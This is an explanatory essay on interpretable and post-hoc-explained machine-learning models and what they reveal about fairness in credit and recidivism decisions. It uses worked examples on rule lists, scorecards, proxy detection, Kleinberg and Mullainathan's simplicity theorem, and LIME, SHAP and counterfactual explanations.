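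The logical point rules out a complete separate explanation of a truly opaque model, but Sokol and Vogt observe that an explanation of only part of a model's behaviour can be exactly true. For example, "You would have qualified with £1,000 less debt" may be correct for one applicant without describing how the model treats anyone else. Rudin objects mainly that such statements may not be useful, since there are often several ways to reverse a denial and the lender does not know which is easiest for the applicant.

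Rudin's next premise is that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the computation itself. A sceptic can easily check this for a short rule list by working through some cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. Short models also tend to need fewer inputs, which leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each piece has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs only three.

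The premise is less secure when only part of a model is interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim" until someone verifies it. The paper's example is attention, a component of many language models that computes a weighted sum. Many researchers took the weights to show how important each word was. But the weights apply to internal representations, and earlier layers may have mixed information from several words into each one. A large weight at one word's position can therefore reflect the influence of another word.

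Even a fully interpretable model leaves out information about the data it was fitted to. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) illustrates this with four well-known small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same fitted line. A reader who saw only the line could not tell which dataset it came from or whether a line suited the data.

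### Accuracy

Rudin's last premise is that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful features, such as credit records. The rule list above had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. However, Rudin also says that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison shows that a short public model can match a secret one, but not that it can match the most accurate complex model. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but according to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

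Rudin suggests a general reason why a simple model might be almost as accurate as a complex one. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, which has to be tested for any particular dataset.

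Not everyone accepts that the loss of accuracy is small. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still says that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features interacting but remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

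Recent comparisons support Rudin most clearly for additive models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 20 datasets by Kruschel and colleagues, in which additive models were competitive in accuracy with five kinds of opaque model. Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested their own additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. On 40 datasets, they also removed a region of the training data and measured accuracy in that region. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

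The model uses every pair of features, which makes it somewhat harder to read, but a version without pairs did less well. With 20 features there would be 20 curves and 190 two-feature surfaces to inspect. A person could examine each one, but would struggle to keep all 210 in mind.

Simpler models have a more mixed record. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, with a maximum of 1. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of simple model also mattered, since on one dataset logistic regression scored 0.358 and the tree 0.932.

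*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a developer has to try several. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

Some of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, also report that their additive model beat the alternatives in most comparisons. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, which makes complex models look better than they are. The same bias could favour new interpretable models.

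On many tabular datasets, an additive model is nearly as accurate as an opaque one, while a rule list or small tree is sometimes much less accurate. A lender can measure the difference on its own data by training both interpretable and opaque models. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

### What counts as interpretable

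There is no generally accepted definition of "interpretable". Sokol and Vogt stress that whether a model is interpretable depends on the reader, since an engineer may understand a model that baffles a loan applicant. Leblanc goes further and calls interpretability an opinion. If Leblanc is right, a lender could call almost any model interpretable, and nobody could prove the lender wrong.

Rudin's reply is that the term has to mean different things in different fields. Laub and colleagues show how a field might settle on a meaning by listing, in advance, six requirements for insurance pricing models. For example, a model must describe exactly how each feature affects the price and which features interact, and leave out unimportant ones. People can disagree about the list, but once they adopt it, an outsider can check whether a model complies.

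Length raises a similar problem. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and a list of 300 rules far exceeds that. But Rudin argues that a long model's individual decisions can still have short explanations. If a lender denies anyone who meets at least one of 300 conditions, such as "one recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts", a denied applicant needs to see only the condition they met. Sokol and Vogt similarly suggest extracting short rules from large trees.

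This works for denied applicants, but an approval depends on all 300 conditions being false. An auditor checking whether any condition singles out a particular group must also examine all of them, by hand or by computer.

### Hybrid models

When an interpretable model is not accurate enough, a developer can use it for the easier cases and send the rest to an opaque model. The tree that Schwartz and colleagues applied to bird photographs is a hybrid of this kind. The interpretable part selects which cases to send, so a reader can see whose cases go to the opaque model.

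Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a hybrid rule list for predicting reoffending. It has three rules:

1. People aged 30 or over with no prior crimes: no reoffending.
2. People aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes: reoffending.
3. People aged 30 or over with one to three prior crimes: no reoffending.

A random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, makes the decision for everyone the rules don't cover. No rule covers people under 24, so the decisions about them are all opaque.

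The study, published in May 2026, measures this kind of inequality. A group's coverage is the share of its members whose decisions come from the interpretable part. The coverage gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group coverage. If the interpretable part decided 80 of 100 cases in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the gap would be 50 percentage points, whatever the decisions were.

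Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four methods of building hybrid models on three datasets: 7,214 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, 48,842 people in US census data on income, and 208,358 people in US survey data on employment. They used ten settings for each method to vary coverage, the share of cases the interpretable part handled. For each setting they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 on random resamples of it, for a total of 10,010 models per method. They kept the models that were almost as accurate as a reference model with similar overall coverage, and measured gaps by age, gender and race on data held out from training.

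Large gaps between groups appeared in nearly every combination of method, dataset and protected feature. Some approached 100 percentage points, so one group almost always got interpretable decisions and another almost never did. On the COMPAS data, one method generally gave African-American defendants lower coverage than the other racial groups.

The gaps were usually largest when the interpretable part handled between a quarter and three quarters of cases. This is partly because of arithmetic. If two groups are the same size, the gap can be as large as 100 points when overall coverage is 50%, but at most 20 points when it is 90%. These limits do not explain why the actual gaps were so large.

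Whether a person got an interpretable decision could also be arbitrary. Among models of similar accuracy, half might give the same person an interpretable decision and half an opaque one. This too was most common at intermediate levels of coverage.

The coverage gaps were fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues modified two of the methods to reject any model with a gap above 5 points on the training data. Gaps on new data fell substantially, with little change in accuracy or in the number of rules. Approval-style measures of fairness often improved as well. In one COMPAS experiment that limited the coverage gap between men and women, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 reduced the average gap in equal opportunity from about 25 points to 18 among the models with the highest coverage. The arbitrariness for individuals barely changed. The researchers left for future work the question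 of whether higher coverage would help people in low-coverage groups better understand decisions about them.

### Language models

None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons above tested a language model. Tables suit interpretable models because each column already has a meaning. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers that individually have no obvious meaning. Sokol and Vogt note that even a short formula is hard to interpret when its inputs are such numbers.

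*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two views in the field. The first is that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. The second is that opaque models can be explained, though with difficulty, and are useful for more tasks. Madsen and colleagues think neither side has had much success. Explanations produced after training have repeatedly proved unfaithful. Interpretable designs for language have often made only part of the model interpretable, as with attention. Another design answers a question by composing a readable program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest", but each step is an opaque network. Many companies also lack the expertise to build interpretable models, so they adopt general-purpose ones and consider explanations later.

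The paper identifies three newer approaches, all of which keep a flexible model but change its training:

- **Training for faithful explanations.** The developer trains the model so that a chosen explanation method describes it accurately. For example, a method might select a few words, and the model learns to decide from those words alone.
- **Making faithfulness measurable.** Deleting an important word should change the answer, but an ordinary model may behave strangely simply because a word is missing. Training the model on incomplete texts makes this test more reliable. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two earlier language models.
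- **Self-explanation.** The model gives reasons along with its answer, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that these reasons reflect how the model reached the answer, since people train models to give convincing reasons without knowing the real ones.

Large pretrained networks can now help produce interpretable models for tabular data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 system that takes a training dataset and outputs the curves of an additive model in a single step. The network is opaque, but users only need to read the curves. This approach does not transfer directly to free text, because free text has no short list of meaningful features to plot.

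A lender could use a language model only to extract facts from documents, such as an applicant's years of employment from a letter, and leave the decision to a rule list. Anyone could then read the rules, but the lender would still have to check whether the language model made more mistakes with letters for one group of applicants than for another.

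## What reading an interpretable model proves about its fairness

A simple argument for the fairness of a readable rule is that anyone can read the whole rule and see that it contains no protected feature, so no decision can depend on one.

Reading an interpretable model can prove fairness through unawareness, which requires that the model not use protected features. If the published text is the complete rule, the lender's software runs it, and it doesn't use sex or race, then two files that differ only in sex or race must get the same decision. This holds for every possible file, including rare cases that an audit of 7,012 random files could easily miss. The reader also needs to check where the inputs come from. The rule "Approve everyone in risk band A" contains no protected feature, but if another program uses sex to assign the bands, the decisions depend on sex.

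Reading a model can also prove that it violates unawareness, as with the rule list that predicts arrest partly from sex. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a scorecard fitted to the records of credit card clients in Taiwan. The scorecard predicts default for anyone with more than 10 points.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment delay, month A | 5 |
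| Payment delay, month B | 5 |
| Payment delay, month C | 2 |
| High payment amount in one particular month | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

A man with delays in months A and B and no other points scores exactly 10, so the card predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 12, so the card predicts that she will default. The five features other than sex have 32 possible combinations, and anyone can check by hand that sex changes the prediction in 7 of them. The card does not show how many women have those combinations. Langlade and colleagues needed the data to find that out. In the data, the card predicted default 4.6 percentage points more often for women than for men.

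Reading a model's rules can show that it doesn't use a protected attribute (fairness through unawareness), but that doesn't prove the model is fair in general. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all depend on who applies, and counterfactual fairness depends on why the groups differ, and neither can be read from the rules.

### A rule that approves homeowners

Suppose a lender's whole rule is "approve anyone who owns a home". The rule satisfies unawareness. If 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 own homes, it approves Group 2 at half the rate of Group 1, well below the four-fifths threshold. If instead 45% of each group owns a home, the same rule satisfies demographic parity.

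Equalised odds and predictive parity also depend on which homeowners would repay. The table below applies the rule to three invented towns. Each town has 100 applicants per group, and 80 of those in Group 1 and 40 of those in Group 2 would repay. Each cell for a group gives the number of homeowners who would repay plus the number who would default.

| Town | Group 1 | Group 2 | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
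|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal ownership, no homeowner defaults | 60 + 0 | 30 + 0 | No (60%, 30%) | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal ownership, some homeowners default | 52 + 8 | 18 + 12 | No (60%, 30%) | No (65%, 45% of repayers) | No (87%, 60%) |
| Equal ownership | 40 + 5 | 24 + 21 | Yes (45%, 45%) | No (50%, 60% of repayers) | No (89%, 53%) |

The rule is identical in all three towns, so a reader cannot tell from its wording which row applies. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) makes the general point that a model's accuracy and its gap in approval rates are defined only relative to a specific dataset.

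Whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on whether group membership affects who owns a home. If banks used to refuse mortgages to members of Group 2, then some Group 2 applicants who rent today would have owned a home had they belonged to Group 1. The rule would deny them because of their group, and so would fail the measure. If group membership has no such effect, the rule passes. Finding out which is true takes historical evidence and a causal model.

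Nor is a gap necessarily discrimination, which, according to the French financial supervisor ACPR (2026), requires a judgement about norms and context.

### Exact approval rates from a small tree

A readable rule becomes much stronger evidence when the reader also has a table describing the population. Everyone who applies ends up at exactly one end point, or leaf, of a decision tree. A group's approval rate is therefore the sum of its shares in the leaves that approve:

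P(D = 1 | A = a) = sum of P(leaf | A = a) over all approving leaves

Suppose a decision tree first splits applicants by whether they own a home. It approves homeowners unless they have recently missed a payment, and approves other applicants only if they have spent more than five years in their job.

| Leaf | Decision | Share of Group 1 | Share of Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, no missed payment | Approve | 50% | 25% |
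| Homeowner, missed payment | Deny | 10% | 5% |
| Not a homeowner, over five years in job | Approve | 12% | 28% |
| Not a homeowner, five years or less in job | Deny | 28% | 42% |

The tree approves 62% of Group 1 (50 + 12) and 53% of Group 2 (25 + 28), a gap of 9 points. The leaf for homeowners adds 25 points to the gap, and the leaf for people with long employment subtracts 16. If a lender dropped the job question to simplify the rule, the gap would widen to 25 points.

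To check equalised odds, the reader adds up the shares in the same way but needs separate tables for people who would repay and people who would default. Lenders rarely have these tables.

The result is exact only if the shares in the table are exact. If they come from a sample, they have the same margins of error as any other audit, and an auditor with black-box access could get the same answer by running the sampled files through the software. An auditor who reads the tree still has some advantages, because they need no access to the software, can redo the sum for a new town before the lender opens a branch there, and can see which leaf produces the gap.

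The table also has to show how features occur together. Suppose an auditor knows only that 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 own homes, and that 80% of Group 1 and 75% of Group 2 have no recent missed payment. The share with both features could be from 40% to 60% in Group 1 and from 5% to 30% in Group 2. The first leaf would then add between 10 and 55 percentage points to the gap.

A tree with 256 leaves needs a longer table but the same addition. For much larger models, the computation becomes a serious obstacle.

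### Removing or defending a proxy

Once the lender sees from the leaf shares that home ownership drives the gap, it can remove that feature or defend it. It could remove the feature by approving everyone without a recent missed payment, which would approve 80% of Group 1 and 75% of Group 2, a gap of 5 points. The lender would then make many more loans, so it would have to check how many borrowers would default. To defend the feature, the lender would have to show that home ownership predicts repayment well enough to justify the gap. Either way, people can argue about a specific feature, which is difficult when a model combines hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow.

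However, inspecting features one at a time can miss a proxy for group membership. Suppose a score adds the points for two features, A and B. Half of Group 1 gets 2 points for A and 0 for B, and the other half gets 0 and 2. Half of Group 2 gets 3 and 1, and the other half gets 1 and 3. Each feature alone is only weakly related to group membership, with a squared correlation of 0.2 if the groups are the same size. But every member of Group 1 totals 2 and every member of Group 2 totals 4, so the score reveals group membership perfectly.

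Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a method for finding such combinations in models that add up weighted features. They allow a component P of the model to include any fraction, from none to all, of each weighted feature. Writing Z for the protected feature and Ŷ for the model's output, they measure two quantities:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

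influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

A component of a model is a proxy if its association with a protected attribute and its influence on the model's output both exceed thresholds the analyst chooses. One version of the detection algorithm either finds a proxy or proves that the model contains none. A faster version can also prove that there are none, but it sometimes reports a proxy where none exists. The analyst can exempt a feature whose use is justified and search for other proxies. In one of two policing datasets, the strongest proxy left after exempting a single feature was much weaker than the strongest overall, which suggests that this feature accounted for much of the problem.

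The method requires the model's weights and data on how the features, including the protected one, vary together. If a lender never records race, outsiders cannot apply the method, even if the lender publishes all the model's weights.

The choice of learning algorithm also affects what a reader sees in the model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to the COMPAS data. Of three models with similar accuracy, one had almost no race effect and another had a strong one. The first came from an algorithm that favours a few strong features. They warn that such an algorithm can move a racial pattern into a correlated feature such as zip code, where readers may not recognise it. A model with a flat curve for race makes little direct use of race, but its scores may still be related to race.

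Deleting the protected feature can also make predictions worse for the group that the deletion was meant to protect. On US census income data, removing sex from an additive model increased its loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Similar figures for race are less reliable because some groups were tiny. The COMPAS data, for example, included only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants.

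### A credit study from 2026

A readable model can still approve groups at very different rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 real applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Alcarva fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, without any sensitive attributes. The model approved applicants from a marginalised group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, a measure called the disparate-impact ratio. Among people who would repay, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

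A neural network had an even lower ratio, 0.58, so the readable model was fairer by this measure, though both ratios were below four-fifths. The network was more accurate. Alcarva measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. The AUC was 0.734 for the logistic regression and 0.792 for the network.

Changing the training method had a larger effect than choosing the readable model. Reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight to weaken the link between group and outcome, raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced AUC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model during training if a second model can infer people's group from the first model's outputs, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. Both the ratio and the AUC were better than those of the original logistic regression.

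Some of these remedies make a model harder to read. The survey *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) notes that transforming the inputs can destroy their ordinary meaning, and that correcting a model's outputs can make the whole process hard to follow. Reweighing avoids both problems, because a reweighed logistic regression is still a list of coefficients.

Readable models can differ widely in fairness. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) compares policies for deciding who should receive which treatment. One readable policy used two sensitive attributes and performed well, but its Cramér's V was 0.459, where 0 means that treatment is unrelated to group and 1 means that the two match completely. A policy of giving everyone the same treatment was just as readable and perfectly fair by this measure, but less effective.

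### How simplification can create inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a rule can harm a disadvantaged group. Applied to lending, their model has a lender rank applicants and approve them from the top down until it has made a chosen number of loans. They judge the ranking by its efficiency (the average quality of approved applicants) and its equity (the share of approved applicants from the disadvantaged group).

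Their main theorem has four conditions:

- Two applicants with the same features are equally good, whichever group they belong to.
- The better the features, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one. If f(x) is the quality of applicants with features x, and μ(x, A) and μ(x, D) are the shares of the population who have those features in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) is higher whenever f(x) is higher.
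- The rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a decision tree does. It ranks each cell by the true average quality of the people in it, and at least one cell mixes people of different quality.
- No two averages are equal by coincidence.

The homeowner rule meets these conditions in the following population, where 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 again own homes.

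| Features | Chance of repaying | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and steady income | 90% | 45 | 15 |
| Home only | 70% | 15 | 15 |
| Steady income only | 60% | 20 | 25 |
| Neither | 30% | 20 | 45 |

The rule ranks all 90 homeowners equally. If the lender has money for 45 loans, it picks half of the homeowners at random. On average, 37.5 borrowers repay and 15 come from Group 2. Suppose the lender instead first approves the 15 Group 2 applicants who have both a home and a steady income, and then picks 30 of the other homeowners at random. Now 38.1 borrowers repay on average and 21 come from Group 2, so both efficiency and equity improve.

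Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, some more complex rule is at least as good on both measures whatever the number of loans, and better on both for at least one number. In some cases, the more complex rule has to randomly treat identical applicants differently.

The improved rule in the example approves a Group 2 applicant ahead of a Group 1 applicant with the same features, which violates unawareness and may be illegal. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that using the group label here repairs harm that the simplification caused. They add that in many settings the disadvantage is one that decision-makers may lawfully consider, such as where a person grew up.

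Adding detail without using group membership may not help the disadvantaged group. With 60 loans, the homeowner rule produces 50 repayments on average and gives 20 loans to Group 2. A lender that also considered income, but not group, would lend to the 60 people with both features. It would get 54 repayments on average but give only 15 loans to Group 2. Alcarva's neural network also had higher accuracy and a wider gap. The theorem guarantees that a better complex rule exists, but a lender who trains a complex model won't necessarily find it.

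Their other theorem shows that any rule that ignores group membership and lumps together people of different quality gives the decision-maker an incentive to use group membership. In the example, a lender that knows both features gains nothing from learning an applicant's group, but a lender that knows only who owns a home does gain, because 85% of Group 1 homeowners would repay, compared with 80% of Group 2 homeowners. If it gave all 60 loans to Group 1 homeowners, it would expect 51 repayments instead of 50, and Group 2 would lose all 20 of its loans.

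A lender that may check only one fact about each applicant can have a stronger incentive to use group membership than a real qualification. Suppose good borrowers are people with at least two of three qualifications, and 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group hold each one, independently of the others. If the groups are the same size and the lender approves half the applicants, approving the advantaged group gives 97.2% good borrowers, while approving everyone with a particular qualification gives 91.0%.

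Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in US policies that stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they lacked this information.

A lower average in one group does not by itself satisfy the theorem's condition about disadvantage, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with a counterexample. Group D has a lower average quality than Group A, at 0.174 compared with 0.182. But among people who have an important feature, Group D averages 0.825 and Group A 0.72, and Group D is also slightly ahead among people who lack it. A simple rule based on that feature and group membership cannot be improved on both measures, and adding group membership to a rule based on the feature alone helps Group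 D. A lender would need detailed data on both groups to know whether its applicants meet the condition.

The theorems also do not cover scorecards or logistic regression, because these models do not sort people into cells and assign each cell its true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan list linear models as an open question. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of features available to a classifier as a proxy for simplicity. The effect on fairness differed across datasets.

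### Choosing among equally accurate models

Other researchers compare models of about equal accuracy, rather than simple rules with complex ones. Two models that each misjudge 10% of applicants can disagree on up to 20% of applicants if they make their mistakes on different people. Their approval gaps can therefore differ widely.

Langlade and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the largest and smallest gaps between groups possible among readable models of a given size and accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, they allowed scorecards with up to 15 non-zero weights. A scorecard's error rate could exceed the best scorecard's by at most 1% of the difference between the best scorecard's error rate and that of a rule giving everyone the same answer. Averaged over five random training samples of 500 people, scorecards at one extreme predicted default 16 percentage points more often for women,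 and those at the other extreme predicted it 6 points more often for men. Decision diagrams, which resemble trees with branches that can rejoin, had a wider range.

There was less choice among shorter models. On the COMPAS data, every five-weight scorecard that met a looser accuracy limit predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for others, by at least 18.7 points on average. Langlade and colleagues suggest that a company could cite such a result to show that a gap was unavoidable. But the company would also have to justify using only five weights, since a longer scorecard might have a smaller gap.

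Some of their claims of inevitability are too strong. They call a bias against women "certifiably inevitable" for Taiwanese scorecards with at most nine weights and a 10% accuracy limit, because even the model most favourable to women predicted default 0.9 points more often for them than for men, on average across five samples. But the standard deviation across those samples was 10.8 points, so at least one sample must have allowed a scorecard that favoured women.

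Laufer and colleagues derive a limit that applies to all models. They define a lender's utility as the share of repayers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ reflects the cost of a default. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ their repayment rates, with b₁ the higher, and n₊ and n₋ the total numbers of repayers and defaulters. If the lender may randomise, a rule with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists exactly when the current utility is no higher than

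U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

The invented lender that approves 65% of Group 1 and 45% of Group 2 approves 90 of 120 repayers and 20 of 80 defaulters. With λ = 1, its utility is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The highest utility possible with equal approval rates is 1 − 100/120 × 0.4, or about 0.67, so the lender could in principle close the gap without losing utility by approving 40 sure repayers from each group. That would require knowing who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues stress that a realistic model may not reach every point their formula allows.

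They therefore tested a practical search. They trained many versions of the same kind of model on random resamples of the training data, took 100 at a time, and selected the one with the smallest gap between groups on a separate set of data. On US census data on income, the selected model's gap on new data was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 points for decision trees and 1.7 points for logistic regression. Utility fell slightly for logistic regression and showed no clear change for trees. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no reliable difference.

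*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company that makes some effort can almost certainly find an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that a model picked at random from an equally accurate set may be significantly more discriminatory than the best one. Both points are consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan, because a lender that uses only short rules may give up some equity compared with the best complex rule and still be able to choose a much fairer short rule than its current one.

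Readability makes it easier to check a model proposed as a fairer alternative. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in a lender's old records and everybody in its new ones. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for future applicants. Anyone reading the rule would see the problem, whereas a large neural network could memorise its training data less visibly. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should consider an alternative's complexity and how it is likely to perform on new people.

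US courts and regulators have not settled how good an alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that they have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to "serve the same purpose". The CFPB's 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims has made the question less pressing for lenders.

A company also needs to know when it may stop searching, since one more attempt might always find a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company keeps training models as long as the likely reduction in disparity is worthwhile. Nobody can reconstruct that search by reading the final model, even if it is interpretable, so the company has to keep records of the models it trained and rejected.

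## Explanations produced after training

Four post-hoc explanation methods are common. LIME and SHAP score how much each feature contributed to one person's decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. A global surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the complicated model's decisions for everyone.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one person. To explain a denial, the software follows four steps:

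1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, each with a random selection of features changed or switched off.
2. It submits the copies to the model and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded scores. The coefficients in this sum are the explanation.

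In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the complicated model's score for copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME needs only black-box access to a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance on an irrelevant word. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that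 describes it faithfully.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to an output, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. Let v(S) be the model's average score given only the features in set S, and let n be the number of features. The value for feature i is

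φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, which is one meaning of "completeness." Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores with this property and two others: missing features get zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features.

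With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets to consider, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. One method, Kernel SHAP, is a form of LIME with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. It needs black-box access and some background files to fill in missing features. Deep SHAP is faster for neural networks but needs white-box access.

### A model that SHAP describes poorly

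Suppose a model approves an applicant exactly when a protected feature A differs from another feature Z. A and Z are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

An applicant with A = 1 and Z = 0 is approved and receives a score of 1. The average score is 0.5. Knowing only A leaves the expected score at 0.5, because Z is equally likely to match A or differ from it, and the same holds for knowing only Z. If the software adds A first, A contributes 0 and Z then contributes 0.5. If it adds Z first, Z contributes 0 and A then contributes 0.5. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is +0.25.

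| A | Z | Decision | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Approve | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | Deny | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | Approve | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | Deny | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The average value attributed to A is zero both among people with A = 1 and among people with A = 0. The model also satisfies demographic parity, because it approves half of each group. Yet changing A alone reverses every decision, which is the largest possible violation of fairness through unawareness.

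Many SHAP reports average the absolute values instead. That gives 0.25 for A, so a reader would at least learn that the model uses it. But an auditor could learn this more simply by submitting each file twice and changing only A.

LIME's result for this model depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose the software tries all four combinations and multiplies a copy's weight by p for each feature that differs from the original. For the approved applicant with A = 1 and Z = 0, the best-fitting sum gives each feature a coefficient of (1 − p)/(1 + p). This is 1/3 if p is 1/2, close to 1 if p is near 0, and close to 0 if p is near 1. The user's choice can therefore make the protected feature look decisive or irrelevant.

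### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested telling people what would have changed the decision. Someone with an income of £30,000 might learn that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. The software searches for a file x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's file x but gets the desired score y′. It minimises

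λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the score is near enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. The search in the paper uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in each input, and so needs some access to the model's internals. Other search methods need only black-box access.

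In the A-and-Z model, an applicant with A = 1 and Z = 1 has two equally close counterfactuals, one changing A and one changing Z. A lender could report only the one that changes Z and still be telling the truth. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that, although a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, one that does not change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

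Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For two Black students, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was to raise their exam score and change their race to white. The counterfactuals for white students did not suggest changing race, so an auditor who saw only those would have missed the problem. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

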